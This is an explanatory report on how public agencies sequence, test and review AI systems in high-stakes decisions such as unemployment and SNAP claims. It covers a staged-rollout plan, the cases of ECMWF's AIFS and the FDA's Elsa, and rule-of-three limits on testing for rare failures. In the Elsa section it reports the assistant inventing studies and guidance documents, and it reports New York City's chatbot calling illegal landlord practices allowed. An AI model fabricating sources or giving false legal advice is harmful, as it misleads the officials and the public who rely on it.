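# Deploying AI systems into high-stakes public decisions: sequencing, testing and independent review

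## What changes when AI enters a public decision process?

Public bodies make a very large number of decisions about individual people, such as who gets unemployment benefit, which scan a radiologist reads first, when an aircraft changes route, and whether a defendant waits for trial in jail. Computers have helped with this work for decades, mostly by following rules that programmers wrote. Machine learning, the method behind most of today's artificial intelligence (AI), does not require experts to supply the rules, as Zuiderveen Borgesius explained in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2018). Developers give the system many examples of a task, and it extracts patterns from them.

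US states are now bringing AI into their benefits offices. Axios reported in *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) that Florida's lawmakers had included an AI check of food-benefit eligibility in the state's 2027 budget, and that New Hampshire was working with Google's Gemini model on unemployment claims. The workload will grow in 2027, when stricter work requirements and more frequent eligibility checks take effect. Code for America (2026), a nonprofit that works on government technology, found that many states limit AI to narrow jobs such as fraud detection, document processing and chat assistants, and that few have a systematic way to measure the results.

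### One claim, from filing to appeal

A decision pipeline is the chain of steps, from intake to appeal, by which a public body reaches and acts on a decision. Unemployment insurance, which pays workers who lose a job through no fault of their own, has a fairly typical pipeline, which *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail.

Suppose a warehouse worker loses a job and files an unemployment claim with the state agency, explaining how the job ended. The agency notifies the employer, who may dispute the account. An adjudicator then checks whether the worker earned enough in the qualifying period and whether the worker was at fault. If the two accounts conflict, the adjudicator questions one or both sides, which can take weeks. The agency sends its decision, and either side can appeal to an administrative law judge. A claim that runs smoothly pays out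 in two to three weeks.

AI can enter at any of these steps. At intake, Code for America's *The Future of Government Services in an AI-Powered World* describes models that sort uploaded documents by type, extract key figures and check whether anything is missing. Maryland has hired the AI developer Anthropic to build an assistant for this kind of work, according to *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026). The assistant will help residents apply for food, medical and cash assistance and help caseworkers verify documents. The program's staff process more than 150,000 documents a month by hand. If a model misreads a pay stub at intake, the error can cause harm much later, because the adjudicator may see only the extracted number.

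The next step is triage, which sorts claims into those that go straight through, those that need a person, and those that look fraudulent. A fraud flag is only a way of sorting cases, but California's unemployment agency stopped payment on 1.1 million claims that a tool from the company Pondera had flagged. According to Ho and colleagues, 600,000 of them turned out to be legitimate.

Nevada uses generative AI to gather the facts of an unemployment claim and draft a recommendation for a staff member to consider. AI can also come in after the official has reached a view. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the federal food benefit that states administer. A caseworker makes a preliminary determination, a language model checks the case file against the state's written instructions, and an experienced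 reviewer looks at whatever the model flags. The simulation allows for reviewers who fail to correct an error that the model has correctly flagged.

AI could also change the notice, the letter that tells a claimant the outcome and the grounds. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) describes the usual letter as boilerplate that cites obscure criteria, and suggests that AI could write one that people understand. Clearer letters would help claimants appeal, since it is hard to contest a refusal without knowing the reasons for it. Nevada planned to use a Google tool to help decide appeals. It would read hearing transcripts and evidence and recommend a ruling, reportedly in five minutes instead of several hours. State officials said a human referee would review every case.

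### How much influence the system has

The same model at the same step can matter a great deal or not at all, depending on what happens to its output. The US standards agency NIST, in its *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary guide to managing AI risk that NIST is now revising, describes arrangements that run from fully manual to fully autonomous. Five degrees along that range are worth separating:

- No effect. Staff run the system only on closed cases or test files, and no live claim passes through it.
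- Shadow mode. The system runs on live claims as they arrive, but its output affects nothing. The agency compares that output with what its staff decided.
- Advisory mode. The system shows its output to a person, who makes the decision.
- Acting unless a person objects. The output takes effect by default, and a person has a chance to stop it.
- Acting alone. The output takes effect, and a person looks at the case only afterwards, if at all.

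An AI system can have more influence over some outcomes than others. In 2020 Wisconsin had a large backlog of unemployment claims, many of them on hold because staff could not immediately verify eligibility. The state worked with Google to train a model on past decisions, and the model gave each held claim a confidence score. The system could release a hold, so that the claimant got paid, or leave it for staff to examine. It could therefore approve claims on its own but could not deny them. That design is sensible, but a wrong approval still costs public money, and the state may later demand repayment from the claimant.

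The official label can also overstate the human's role. Zuiderveen Borgesius noted that people may follow a computer's advice blindly or to reduce their own responsibility, a tendency known as automation bias. When an adjudicator has a long queue and a ready-made recommendation, an advisory AI can come close to deciding alone.

### What makes a decision high-stakes

One obvious change is the size of the harm. Axios describes an algorithm that Arkansas used to set hours of home care under Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. Thousands of residents lost hours. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who successfully sued, found that the state had not projected how large the cuts would be, and that for more than a year and a half nobody on its staff could explain how the algorithm worked.

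It also matters whether anyone can undo the harm. An agency can pay a late benefit in full, although the claimant may have gone months without it. However, it cannot go back and provide care that a disabled person missed. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes that public institutions classify each use of AI partly by how reversible its errors are.

People affected by a public decision may be unable to refuse it or go elsewhere. Someone who distrusts one bank's lending model can try another bank, but an unemployed worker has only one state agency to deal with. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) adds that the people who depend most on correct benefit decisions are also the least equipped to challenge wrong ones.

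The last element is how many people one fault affects. Michigan's automated fraud-detection system accused nearly 40,000 unemployment applicants of fraud, and Ho and colleagues put its error rate at 93%. One careless investigator could not have wrongly accused so many people. A decision can be high-stakes on some of these counts and not on others. For example, a scan read too late may kill a single patient, while a faulty document check may delay a modest payment to a hundred thousand households.

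Governments that regulate their own use of AI have to draw a line somewhere, and the US line is a useful example. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office to federal agencies, calls AI "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of the following:

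- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including classified information

A system can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. OMB also lists uses it presumes are high-impact, including benefits adjudication, fraud detection in government services, patient diagnosis, traffic control and pretrial detention.

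Whether a system meets OMB's definition depends largely on whether its output is the "principal basis" for a decision. OMB accepts that AI can be part of a sensitive pipeline without meeting that condition. But a caseworker who adopts nine in ten of the AI's recommendations could still describe it as one input among several, and it is hard for an outsider to tell whether that is true. The definition also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, however much harm it can do. It has no test for whether a decision can be reversed or how many people it affects. It applies to federal agencies, but states run unemployment insurance and SNAP.

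### The vocabulary of testing and launch

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that it does what its users need. *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* gives software engineer Barry Boehm's 1984 version, in which verification answers the question "am I building the product right?" and validation answers "am I building the right product?" Scukanec and van Gaasbeek (2011) add that validation should have representative operators use the product in a representative environment. For the warehouse worker's claim, verification would establish that the software applies the state's earnings threshold as written, and validation would establish that adjudicators with a real backlog reach correct decisions with it.

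The remaining terms concern the move from an old system to a new one. Cutover is the moment when work moves to the new system. Parallel running means operating both systems at once and comparing them. Rollback means returning to the earlier system or version after a fault. In a staged rollout, the agency expands the system's use in steps and decides at each one whether to continue, stop or go back. An exit criterion is a result, set in advance, that one stage must reach before the next begins.

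The US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which oversees SNAP, issued go-live requirements for new eligibility systems in 2023. States must plan a rollback and describe the circumstances in which they would "fall back" to the old system. USDA also requires a live pilot, in which the new system handles the full caseload of a limited area, usually for at least three months. Running the old and new systems in parallel does not satisfy that requirement. One commenter on the department's testing rule asked for parallel testing instead, objecting that USDA's pilot would force a state to keep two systems running and synchronized. That is a real burden, but rollback requires something similar, since a state can only fall back to a system that still works.

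### How AI differs from ordinary software

These terms all predate machine learning, and some fit AI poorly. Verification, for example, requires a specification to check the system against. A programmer can specify an earnings threshold and test every value around it, but nobody can fully specify how to judge whether a worker had good reason to quit. NIST notes that for AI the correct answers may not exist or may not be available, and that deciding what to test is also difficult.

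The usual test of a model is to compare it with past human decisions. Wisconsin's model learned from about four million claims that people had already adjudicated, and a state official said that "it made no mistakes". Ho and colleagues could not establish what that meant. Past human decisions are an unreliable standard in any case, because a model that agreed with them perfectly would reproduce their errors. Federal auditors regularly score samples of unemployment decisions, and from 2010 to 2019 states met the acceptable level only 52% of the time. In SNAP, 45% of denials in 2023 were inaccurate or procedurally improper.

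Performance also depends on which cases come in. In the early months of the pandemic, regular unemployment claims ran at eleven to thirty-three times their previous volume, and a model built on the earlier claims would have been applied to a different population. NIST describes this problem as data becoming stale relative to the setting in which the system is used. During the six months in which Wisconsin used its model, the projected weekly error rate ranged from 5.5% to 26.8%. Some of that spread may be noise or a changing mix of holds, but a single error rate measured before launch would not have shown it. The state's auditors criticized the agency for relying on its initial tests. The agency replied that it needed to retrain the model only after a significant change, such as a new law or policy.

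The model may change after purchase. A programmer can usually list the rules that an update to ordinary software changed, but nobody can do that for a retrained model with billions of parameters. OMB calls an update, or a change in how an agency uses the system, a "significant modification" if it makes earlier evaluations or training misleading. An agency that buys access to a vendor's model may learn of a change only from a shift in the results.

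Like ordinary software, an AI system repeats the same error pattern across every case. Human staff make different mistakes from one another, and colleagues have some chance of noticing them. The AI system's error pattern can be very hard to find and describe, whereas someone can eventually point to the faulty line in a rules-based program.

Staff change how they work around the system, so its accuracy alone is a poor guide to how well the office will perform. In 2021, Connecticut introduced a bot to prepare SNAP renewals. It was rule-following automation that OMB would not count as AI, but the lesson applies to AI too. Many workers did not trust the bot and redid its work, and the average time to a decision went up. In one of the three states in the same case studies, some staff thought the bot's requests for review were notes from a colleague who was shirking. The Internal Revenue Service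 had a related problem around 1989, when it piloted a program that guided its telephone staff through taxpayers' questions. Accuracy seemed to rise by 21%, but congressional auditors found that the agency had not checked whether staff used the program properly, or at all.

A public body that wants to use AI in a decision process must solve three problems. For sequencing, it must decide in what order the system should gain influence and what result should permit each increase. For testing, it must work out what a trial can establish when the cases, the model and the staff's habits may all change after the trial ends. For review, it must decide who, apart from the builder and the agency that wants the system, examines the evidence, and whether that person can stop the system's use.

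## In what order should an AI system gain influence over decisions?

How much an agency can learn about an AI system depends on how much influence the system has over decisions. While the output changes nothing, the agency can find many technical errors without harming claimants, but it learns little about how staff will use the system. Once the output takes effect automatically, the agency sees how the system performs in practice, but its mistakes harm claimants. The aim of a staged rollout is to learn as much as possible in the harmless stages before moving to the risky ones.

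### The stages

The first step is usually replay, in which the agency runs the system on closed cases and compares its output with the recorded decisions. This is quick and catches crude faults. UK planning authorities, for example, must publish planning applications while protecting the personal information in them. *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning* (Malmqvist and Barber, 2026) describes an AI system that finds the details staff need to remove. In a test that drew on 440 documents planners had already processed, the system found 97% of names and 92% of signatures.

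Replay treats the recorded answer as correct, though in the planning test that answer usually came from a single planner. A closed file may also contain papers that arrived after the decision, such as an employer's late reply, so the system can look better on old files than it would have when the decision was made. A system that fails at this stage goes back to its developers.

Shadow mode tests the system on live claims, with documents missing and today's mix of claimants, so the agency can check whether the data feeds work and whether accuracy holds from week to week. But when the AI and the adjudicator disagree, the agency knows only that at least one of them was wrong. Experienced staff therefore need to decide a sample of claims afresh, without seeing either answer. The sample has to include claims on which the AI and the adjudicator agreed, since both may have made the same mistake.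 If accuracy is much lower than in replay, the old files probably did not resemble current ones, and the system should go back to replay on cases that do.

Shadow mode cannot show how people use the output, so the next stage is advisory mode at a few sites, where an agency can find out whether staff catch the AI's errors and whether the advice saves time. Users in the planning test accepted 92% of the suggestions, and the median time per document fell from 65 to 35 seconds. A high acceptance rate could mean that the system is accurate or that staff have stopped checking, so it is more useful to count how many of the AI's wrong recommendations staff corrected. If most go uncorrected, the system should return to shadow mode while the agency changes the screens or the training. OMB exempts some pilots from its usual safeguards, so for federal agencies this can also be the stage with the least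 formal protection.

Pilot sites get unusual attention from developers and managers, so their results are a poor guide to how the tool will perform in other offices. In the fourth stage, the agency extends advisory mode to more offices while others keep working without the tool, and compares error rates and payment times between the two groups over the same weeks. Without a comparison group, an improvement after launch might come from a lighter caseload or a change in the law. Slow effects, such as staff losing skills, may still not show up. If the offices with the tool do worse, the agency should return to using it only at the pilot sites.

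In the next stage, the system acts automatically on a narrow class of cases in which mistakes are relatively easy to reverse, as Wisconsin's model for releasing held payments did. This stage tests the AI's confidence score, because that score now determines which cases a person reviews. The agency also loses its basis for comparison, since staff no longer decide the automatic cases. A random share of the eligible cases should therefore still go to staff, and if the automatic decisions turn out worse than theirs, the system should return to advisory mode.

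Full use means the widest scope that the evidence supports, and people may still make many of the decisions. Errors too rare to appear in a pilot will start to appear at this stage, but the agency will notice them only if it keeps checking samples. If errors rise and stay high, the agency should narrow the system's scope again.

### Exit criteria and who applies them

An exit criterion is only useful if the agency sets it before seeing the results. After months of work on a pilot, most managers can find a reason to accept a result that narrowly misses the criterion.

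Inagaki (2026), in *How We Deploy AI, and Why We Do It Carefully*, describes how Recidiviz, a nonprofit that builds software for prisons and probation offices, releases AI tools in gated phases. One tool transcribes and summarizes meetings between officers and the people they supervise. In the first phase, one or two officers use it with Recidiviz staff present for at most 20 meetings a week, and human reviewers read every output within two business days. In the second, up to five officers use it on their own for up to 50 meetings a week. People still read every output, and a second AI system grades them too. The third phase allows ten officers and 200 meetings a week, and people read 10% of the outputs, including all that the AI grader flags. The fourth has no weekly cap.

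Reviewers sort errors by consequence. A note that a client uses drugs, when the client said the opposite, is "bad", and a wrong timestamp is "partial". The rates of both kinds of error must fall below limits that tighten with each phase, and a sustained rise in errors sends the tool back to the previous phase. Separating the two kinds is good design, because a single accuracy figure would count them equally. But Inagaki does not give the limits, and the reviewers work for Recidiviz, so an outsider cannot tell how hard the limits are to meet.

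Someone also has to decide whether the system advances. In *Beyond Model Readiness*, Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026) recommend that technical leads, compliance experts, frontline staff and an external reviewer assess the agency before a pilot and revisit the assessment at every later stage. When several offices share authority, the assessment should go to a governance committee. It seems sensible to make it easier to move back a stage than to advance. For example, a committee might have to approve each advance, while the manager who runs the live service could pause the system within hours.

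### Where to start, and in what order to expand

A simple first site has an ordinary mix of cases, enough staff and some slack. If the system fails there, few people suffer and the staff can absorb the extra work. But if it passes, the agency learns little about how it would perform in an office with many disputed claims. The agency would learn more from a difficult site, but failures there hurt more people and are harder to trace, because the office already had problems.

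Shadow mode removes much of this conflict. An agency can run the system silently on claims from every office, including the hardest, and learn where it is inaccurate without harming anyone. The live pilot then only has to show how staff respond, so it can start at a manageable site. A second site that differs from the first is still useful. Malmqvist and Barber's planning system was piloted in four varied UK authorities, including a large rural one with about 6,000 applications a year and a mainly industrial and residential one with about 2,000. In all four, an officer must confirm each suggestion before the system acts on it.

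After the first sites, a stepped-wedge rollout lets an agency measure the tool's effects while expanding its use. All the remaining offices start without the tool, and groups of them join at fixed intervals in random order until every office has it. At each step, the agency compares the offices that have joined with those still waiting. Because every office eventually gets the tool, the design is easier to accept than a trial in which half of them never do. The random order stops managers from sending the tool to the best offices first.

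Use of the tool grows over time in this design, so anything else that changes over time can look like an effect of the tool. Analysts therefore usually model each office's error rate in a given month as the sum of three parts: the office's normal level, an effect of that month on all offices, and the effect of the tool. They can estimate the month's effect because some offices have the tool and others do not. The design is weaker if staff transfer between offices and take new habits with them, or if a model update halfway through mixes the effects of two different tools. The agency must also be willing to stop the rollout, even though the schedule assumes that every office will eventually join.

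### A plan for 10,000 claims a week

Suppose a benefits agency has 20 offices of equal size that together decide 10,000 claims a week. Its 200 adjudicators each decide 50 claims a week, and audits suggest that they get 8% of claims wrong. The agency wants an AI system that recommends a decision on each claim. All the figures in this plan are illustrative.

| Stage | Claims the AI can affect | Duration | Result needed to advance |
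| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replay on 20,000 closed claims | None | 6 weeks | On 1,000 claims that a panel decides afresh, the AI is wrong no more often than staff were, and wrongly denies no more claims |
| Shadow mode on all live claims | None | 12 weeks | The same result on 1,200 live claims, and an AI error rate of at most 11% in every four-week block |
| Advisory mode in two offices | 10% | 8 weeks | Staff correct at least half of the AI's wrong recommendations, and claimants wait no longer |
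| Stepped-wedge rollout in the other 18 offices | 10%, rising to 100% | 28 weeks | Offices with the tool make fewer wrong decisions than offices without it in the same weeks |
| Automatic approval of clear claims | 5% automatic, then 20%; advice on the rest | 12 weeks | Wrong approvals are no more common than among similar claims that staff decide |
| Full use | Up to 40% automatic; 5% with no AI; advice on the rest | No fixed end | Quarterly review, with a return to the previous stage if errors rise |

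The panel consists of senior adjudicators who do not see the AI's answer or the original decision. From the second stage on, it checks a random 100 claims a week. An AI exactly as good as the staff would pass each of the first two gates at most about half the time, because chance would decide which side came out ahead, so an AI has to be better than the staff to pass reliably. In the advisory stage the panel would check 800 claims. If the AI is wrong on 8% of them, it would make 64 wrong recommendations. That is enough to tell whether staff correct most of them or hardly any, but too few to tell a 45% correction rate from a 55% one. Detecting a smaller difference takes more claims.

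For the stepped wedge, the agency would randomly assign the 18 offices to six groups of three. No office would use the tool for the first four weeks, and then one group would start using it every four weeks. Over the 28 weeks, staff would decide about 126,000 claims with the tool and 126,000 without it.

The agency never lets the AI deny a claim by itself. Even with that limit, the five stages before full use take 66 weeks, which is a long time for an agency with a backlog. A real agency might shorten the stepped wedge if early results were clearly good. I would be more reluctant to shorten shadow mode, because its only effect on claimants is the delay.

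### Rollback and the old process

Returning to an earlier version of the software is relatively easy. Under *Statement 36*, part of the Australian government's guidance on AI, agencies should check that a new version is working properly before sending it traffic, and shift traffic gradually between the old and new versions. They should also define critical failures that trigger an automatic return to the last stable version. For other failures, a person decides what to do.

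Restoring the software does not correct the decisions it has already affected. The agency needs a record of which version handled each claim so that staff can find the affected claims and decide them again. It also needs a way to decide claims without AI, in case every version has the same fault.

That second requirement is expensive, as the planned agency shows. At full use the AI approves 4,000 claims a week and staff decide 6,000, which takes 120 adjudicators. If the agency cut its staff to that number and then had to switch the AI off for six weeks, the backlog would grow by 4,000 claims a week to 24,000, more than two weeks of intake. The 120 adjudicators would have no spare capacity to clear it. The agency should therefore keep more staff than it needs on an ordinary day, at least through the first year, or have a firm arrangement to borrow them.

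The remaining staff also need practice working without the AI, so 5% of claims never go through it. With 500 such claims a week, each of the 120 adjudicators would spend one week in twelve working unaided. Those claims also let the agency keep measuring how people perform without the AI after the stepped wedge ends.

### Updates and simultaneous changes

An updated model is in some respects a new system. It may be better on average but worse on a particular kind of claim, and staff who have learned where the old version fails will look for errors in the wrong places. According to Inagaki, Recidiviz keeps evaluating after launch because the underlying models are unpredictable. Before a change, it runs the same test on the old and new versions. How many earlier stages an update should repeat depends on its size. A small change in instructions might need a replay and two weeks in shadow mode,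 while a different vendor's model should probably repeat the advisory stage as well.

It's also much easier to trace a fault if only one major component changes at a time. Suppose an agency replaces its model and its claims database in the same week, and the error rate rises from 6% to 9%. The cause might be the new model, the new database, or a mismatch between them. The agency could find out by testing all four combinations of old and new, but only if it had kept the old model and the old database working. The Federal Aviation Administration faces the same difficulty on a much larger scale because it launched its SMART tool during its overhaul of air traffic control.

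### How ECMWF introduced AIFS

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) serves national weather services in 35 countries. Its main forecasting model, the Integrated Forecasting System, calculates the weather from the laws of physics. The centre also built the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), a machine-learning model trained on records of past weather.

AIFS, ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model, ran for about a year before it became an official product. ECMWF has archived its forecasts from February 2024 onwards, and according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), the model ran four times a day in a pre-operational test phase. Member states and other users tried the forecasts, and ECMWF refined the model in response. On February 25, 2025, ECMWF made AIFS operational, with round-the-clock support, and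 kept its physics-based model running beside it (ECMWF, 2025). AIFS was up to 20% better than the physics-based model on some measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones.

Both models start from the same initial conditions, so any difference between their forecasts comes from the models themselves. This also means that an error in those conditions affects both, and that AIFS cannot run without part of the older system.

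Running the two systems side by side also showed where AIFS was weak. Pinnington, Prieto Nemesio and Moldovan, in *Operational release of AIFS Single 1.0*, report that it forecasts small-scale extremes poorly, because training to minimize average squared error discourages extreme predictions. They also report that AIFS accurately forecast a snowfall on the US Gulf Coast in January 2025 four days ahead, though snowfall of that kind is expected there only about once a century. They take such cases as a sign that the model has learned some atmospheric physics. That may be right, but one successful forecast is weak evidence about rare events. In July 2025, ECMWF added an ensemble version, which produces 51 slightly different forecasts to show the range of possible outcomes, and ran it beside the physics-based system too.

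ECMWF planned to introduce the second version of AIFS alongside a new cycle of the physics-based model so that AIFS would be compatible with the new starting data, according to its newsletter. That is a reasonable engineering choice, but changing both models at once makes it harder to tell which one caused a change in the gap between them.

The centre had advantages that a benefits agency lacks. It could see within days which forecast was right, and publishing a forecast does not change the weather. Running both models adds little cost because AIFS uses about a thousandth of the energy of the older one, whereas a benefits agency would have to pay people to decide claims a second time.

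### How the FDA introduced Elsa

The US Food and Drug Administration, which reviews medicines and medical devices, moved much faster with its generative AI assistant. The FDA (2025) announced in May that it had completed a pilot with scientific reviewers, and its commissioner, Marty Makary, told every center to begin deployment immediately and finish by June 30. The announcement gave no error rate. Its evidence was Makary's enthusiasm and one official's remark that tasks that used to take three days now took minutes. The FDA moved to the next stage because of a date, whereas an exit criterion would have required the pilot to achieve a specified result first.

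The FDA launched the tool, called Elsa, across the agency in early June. It ran on Anthropic's Claude model and helped staff read, write and summarize. The agency was already using it to speed up reviews of clinical trial protocols and to pick priorities for inspection. Developers planned to add capabilities after the launch as they learned how employees used it.

Problems soon appeared. Gizmodo's *FDA's New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies* summarizes CNN's interviews with six current and former employees. Three had found Elsa helpful for tasks such as meeting notes, and three said it made up studies. In NOTUS's *'They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software'*, a reviewer said they had stopped using Elsa for letters that cite FDA guidance, because it invented guidance documents so convincing that colleagues went looking for them. The health department replied that all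 language models hallucinate, that the FDA had added guardrails and training, and that the tool had markedly improved efficiency. Checking citations at one center for a few weeks would probably have revealed the fault before the whole agency had the tool.

More than 70% of FDA staff were using Elsa by December 2025, according to the agency figure in Mendez (2025), *FDA Deploys Agentic AI Capabilities for Agency Employees*. That shows staff find it useful or convenient, but it is weak evidence of its accuracy. The same month, the FDA gave all employees agentic AI, which can plan and carry out multi-step tasks.

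In early 2026 the model underlying the FDA's Elsa AI changed from Claude to Google's Gemini. Chew and Yang (2026) describe the switch as sudden in *FDA's Elsa AI Switches From Claude To Gemini*. In a second article, *Elsa's AI Model Migration*, they report that President Trump had ordered it after a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and that it was happening with little transparency. An agency that depends on one vendor can thus lose its last stable version for reasons unrelated to performance.

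The FDA made a still larger change in May, when it announced Elsa 4.0 along with a new data platform, HALO, which merged more than 40 separate systems. Staff, who had previously gathered documents and entered them by hand, could now search the merged data through Elsa. Athni (2026), in *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*, warns that an error in retrieval can now spread through a whole review. If reviewers notice more errors, they will also find it hard to tell whether Elsa or the merged data caused them.

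Officials have given an accuracy figure for one use, AI-assisted redaction of public records. Skadden's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* (2026) puts it at 98%, though the remaining 2% could include trade secrets. The reviewer who spoke to NOTUS did not connect Elsa to a wrong drug approval. But because every center got the tool within weeks, the FDA has no comparison group of reviewers without it to help show whether the quality of reviews has changed.

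More than a year after the launch, the FDA was still developing the governance that usually precedes a pilot. By July 2026 the people who had led the rollout had left. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported the departures of Makary, the chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer, and quoted an industry executive who found the governance of agency-wide AI unclear. In November the FDA described two councils that oversee its use of AI and limited staff to using it in an "assistive capacity", according to *FDA Publishes Update on Use of "Super Intelligence" in Human Foods Program* (National Law Review, 2026). (An executive order of September 2026 requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".)

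### Is the institution ready?

Many of Elsa's difficulties came from the agency around it. Legara and colleagues argue that an assessment of the model should come with an assessment of the institution that will use it, for that particular system and at that particular scale. They propose five dimensions:

- institutional and operational fit, including who can approve or refuse the launch and whether the tool suits frontline work
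- data, including whether the agency can lawfully obtain enough representative cases
- human oversight, including whether qualified reviewers exist and have the authority to override the output
- money for maintenance and retraining after the pilot, and a plan for changes of leadership
- legal readiness, including consent and a way for people to contest results

The evidence comes from two projects in a large public school system. One estimates children's body measurements from photographs to identify those who may need a referral. The team had an early model within two months, but needed more than six additional months to collect data from more schools because each site required approvals and coordination. The other project looks for signs of learning difficulty in recordings of children reading aloud. Before wider use, internal reviewers asked for limits on who could see the risk scores,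 a comparison with existing screening, and a formal route for referring children. Both systems worked well enough to continue, but remained at or near the pilot stage.

Both projects stalled before reaching wide use, so they cannot show that readiness predicts success. Legara and colleagues acknowledge that they have not validated the framework, but they call each dimension "independently necessary", which seems stronger than two cases can support. Their practical advice is better founded. They match the response to the gap rather than adding the dimensions up into a score. Some gaps, such as having no legal basis for sharing data, should stop a system. Others, such as too few trained operators, should confine it to a pilot, and some only need monitoring.

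Human oversight was probably the FDA's weakest dimension. Elsa invents references, so the agency needed people with time to check them, but it had recently lost many of those people. The government dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025, two months before Elsa's launch, and began to rehire some of them in May, as Athni recounts. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) found the agency still short-staffed in November 2026.

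The benefits agency in the staging plan could apply the same test before it starts. If two senior adjudicators decide each of the 100 claims sampled every week, the panel needs the equivalent of four full-time people. An agency that cannot spare four senior adjudicators from its backlog is not ready for shadow mode, however accurate the model was in replay.

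## What can testing establish before launch?

In the benefits agency's staging plan, a panel checks 1,000 closed claims and then 1,200 live ones before the AI influences any decision. These samples are large enough to measure an ordinary error rate of around 8%. But some errors are much rarer and much worse, such as attaching one claimant's wages to another's file. Even if the panel finds no such error in the 1,200 live claims, the true rate, though clearly low, could still be high enough to harm several people every day.

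### The rule of three

If a system handles n cases without a failure, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n.

The derivation is short. Let p be the chance that the system fails on any one case. If the cases are independent, the chance that it gets all n of them right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

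(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so n × p is about 3, and p is about 3/n.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of operations with no complications, and advised using it for more than 30 cases. For the benefits agency, 1,200 clean claims give an upper bound on the error rate of 0.25%, or 1 in 400. At 10,000 claims a week, an error rate that high would affect 25 claimants a week.

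The number of clean cases needed grows quickly as the tolerable failure rate falls:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean cases needed | At 10,000 cases a week | At 500 cases a week | If a panel checks 100 a week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | Under a day | Under a week | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2 days | 6 weeks | 30 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 weeks | 60 weeks | Almost 6 years |
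| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 30 weeks | Over 11 years | Over 57 years |

A small agency would need sixty weeks of testing to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, and the vendor may well have replaced the model by then. If one failure occurs during testing, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of cases tested. The agency would then need about 47,000 cases in total, with no second failure, to support the same claim.

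The last column matters most in practice. In shadow mode, the agency's computers can run 30,000 claims through the AI in three weeks, but a claim counts as clean only if someone has checked it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, similarly advises readers of studies that report no harm to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for it. A simple program can do some of the checking, such as finding every case in which two claimants share a wage record, which leaves the panel free for questions that need judgment.

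The rule also holds only if the system stays the same and future cases resemble the tested ones. For example, a test on thirty thousand claims from a quiet autumn is weak evidence of how the system will perform in the week a large factory closes.

One objection to 3/n is that people tend to treat this ceiling as an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that using such bounds to be conservative can backfire in later calculations, and that analysts should combine the test results with everything else they know. That is good advice for planning, since an agency that budgeted for 25 wage mix-ups a week would probably hire too many investigators. It is riskier advice for approving a launch, because much of the agency's information about a new system comes from the company selling it.

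Testing is much better at showing that a system is bad than that it is good. In October 2023, New York City released a chatbot to advise people on running small businesses. It sometimes described illegal practices by landlords as allowed, according to *To AI or Not to AI* (Srinivasan and Laird, 2025). A housing lawyer would probably have found that fault in an afternoon by testing the chatbot with a few dozen questions.

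### Failures too rare to test for

Some systems need failure rates far below anything in the table. The usual requirement for critical equipment on airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years. The requirement is not excessive, because even at this rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. The paper also mentions a US air traffic control project that allowed one key computer system at most 3 seconds of downtime a year.

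Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, reached the same conclusion in the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, it would run for more than 1.1 million years before its first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut that to 114 years.

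They then examined two ways around the problem. Developers can fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the trend of improvement. For one experimental program, the trend reached the required failure rate only after 23 fixes, and finding the last of those faults would have taken about 340,000 years of running. Alternatively, separate teams can write several versions of the program and take a vote of their outputs, so that one version's mistake does no harm. This works if the versions fail independently. Two independent versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together a thousand times as often, testers would probably still not see it happen in 100 years of running.

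Littlewood and Strigini argue that an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t hours without failure should believe there is an even chance that it will fail within the next t hours. To expect an even chance of a billion more hours without failure, the observer must therefore first watch a billion failure-free hours. Other evidence helps, such as the developer's record with similar products, but Littlewood and Strigini found that it helps much less than engineers tend to assume.

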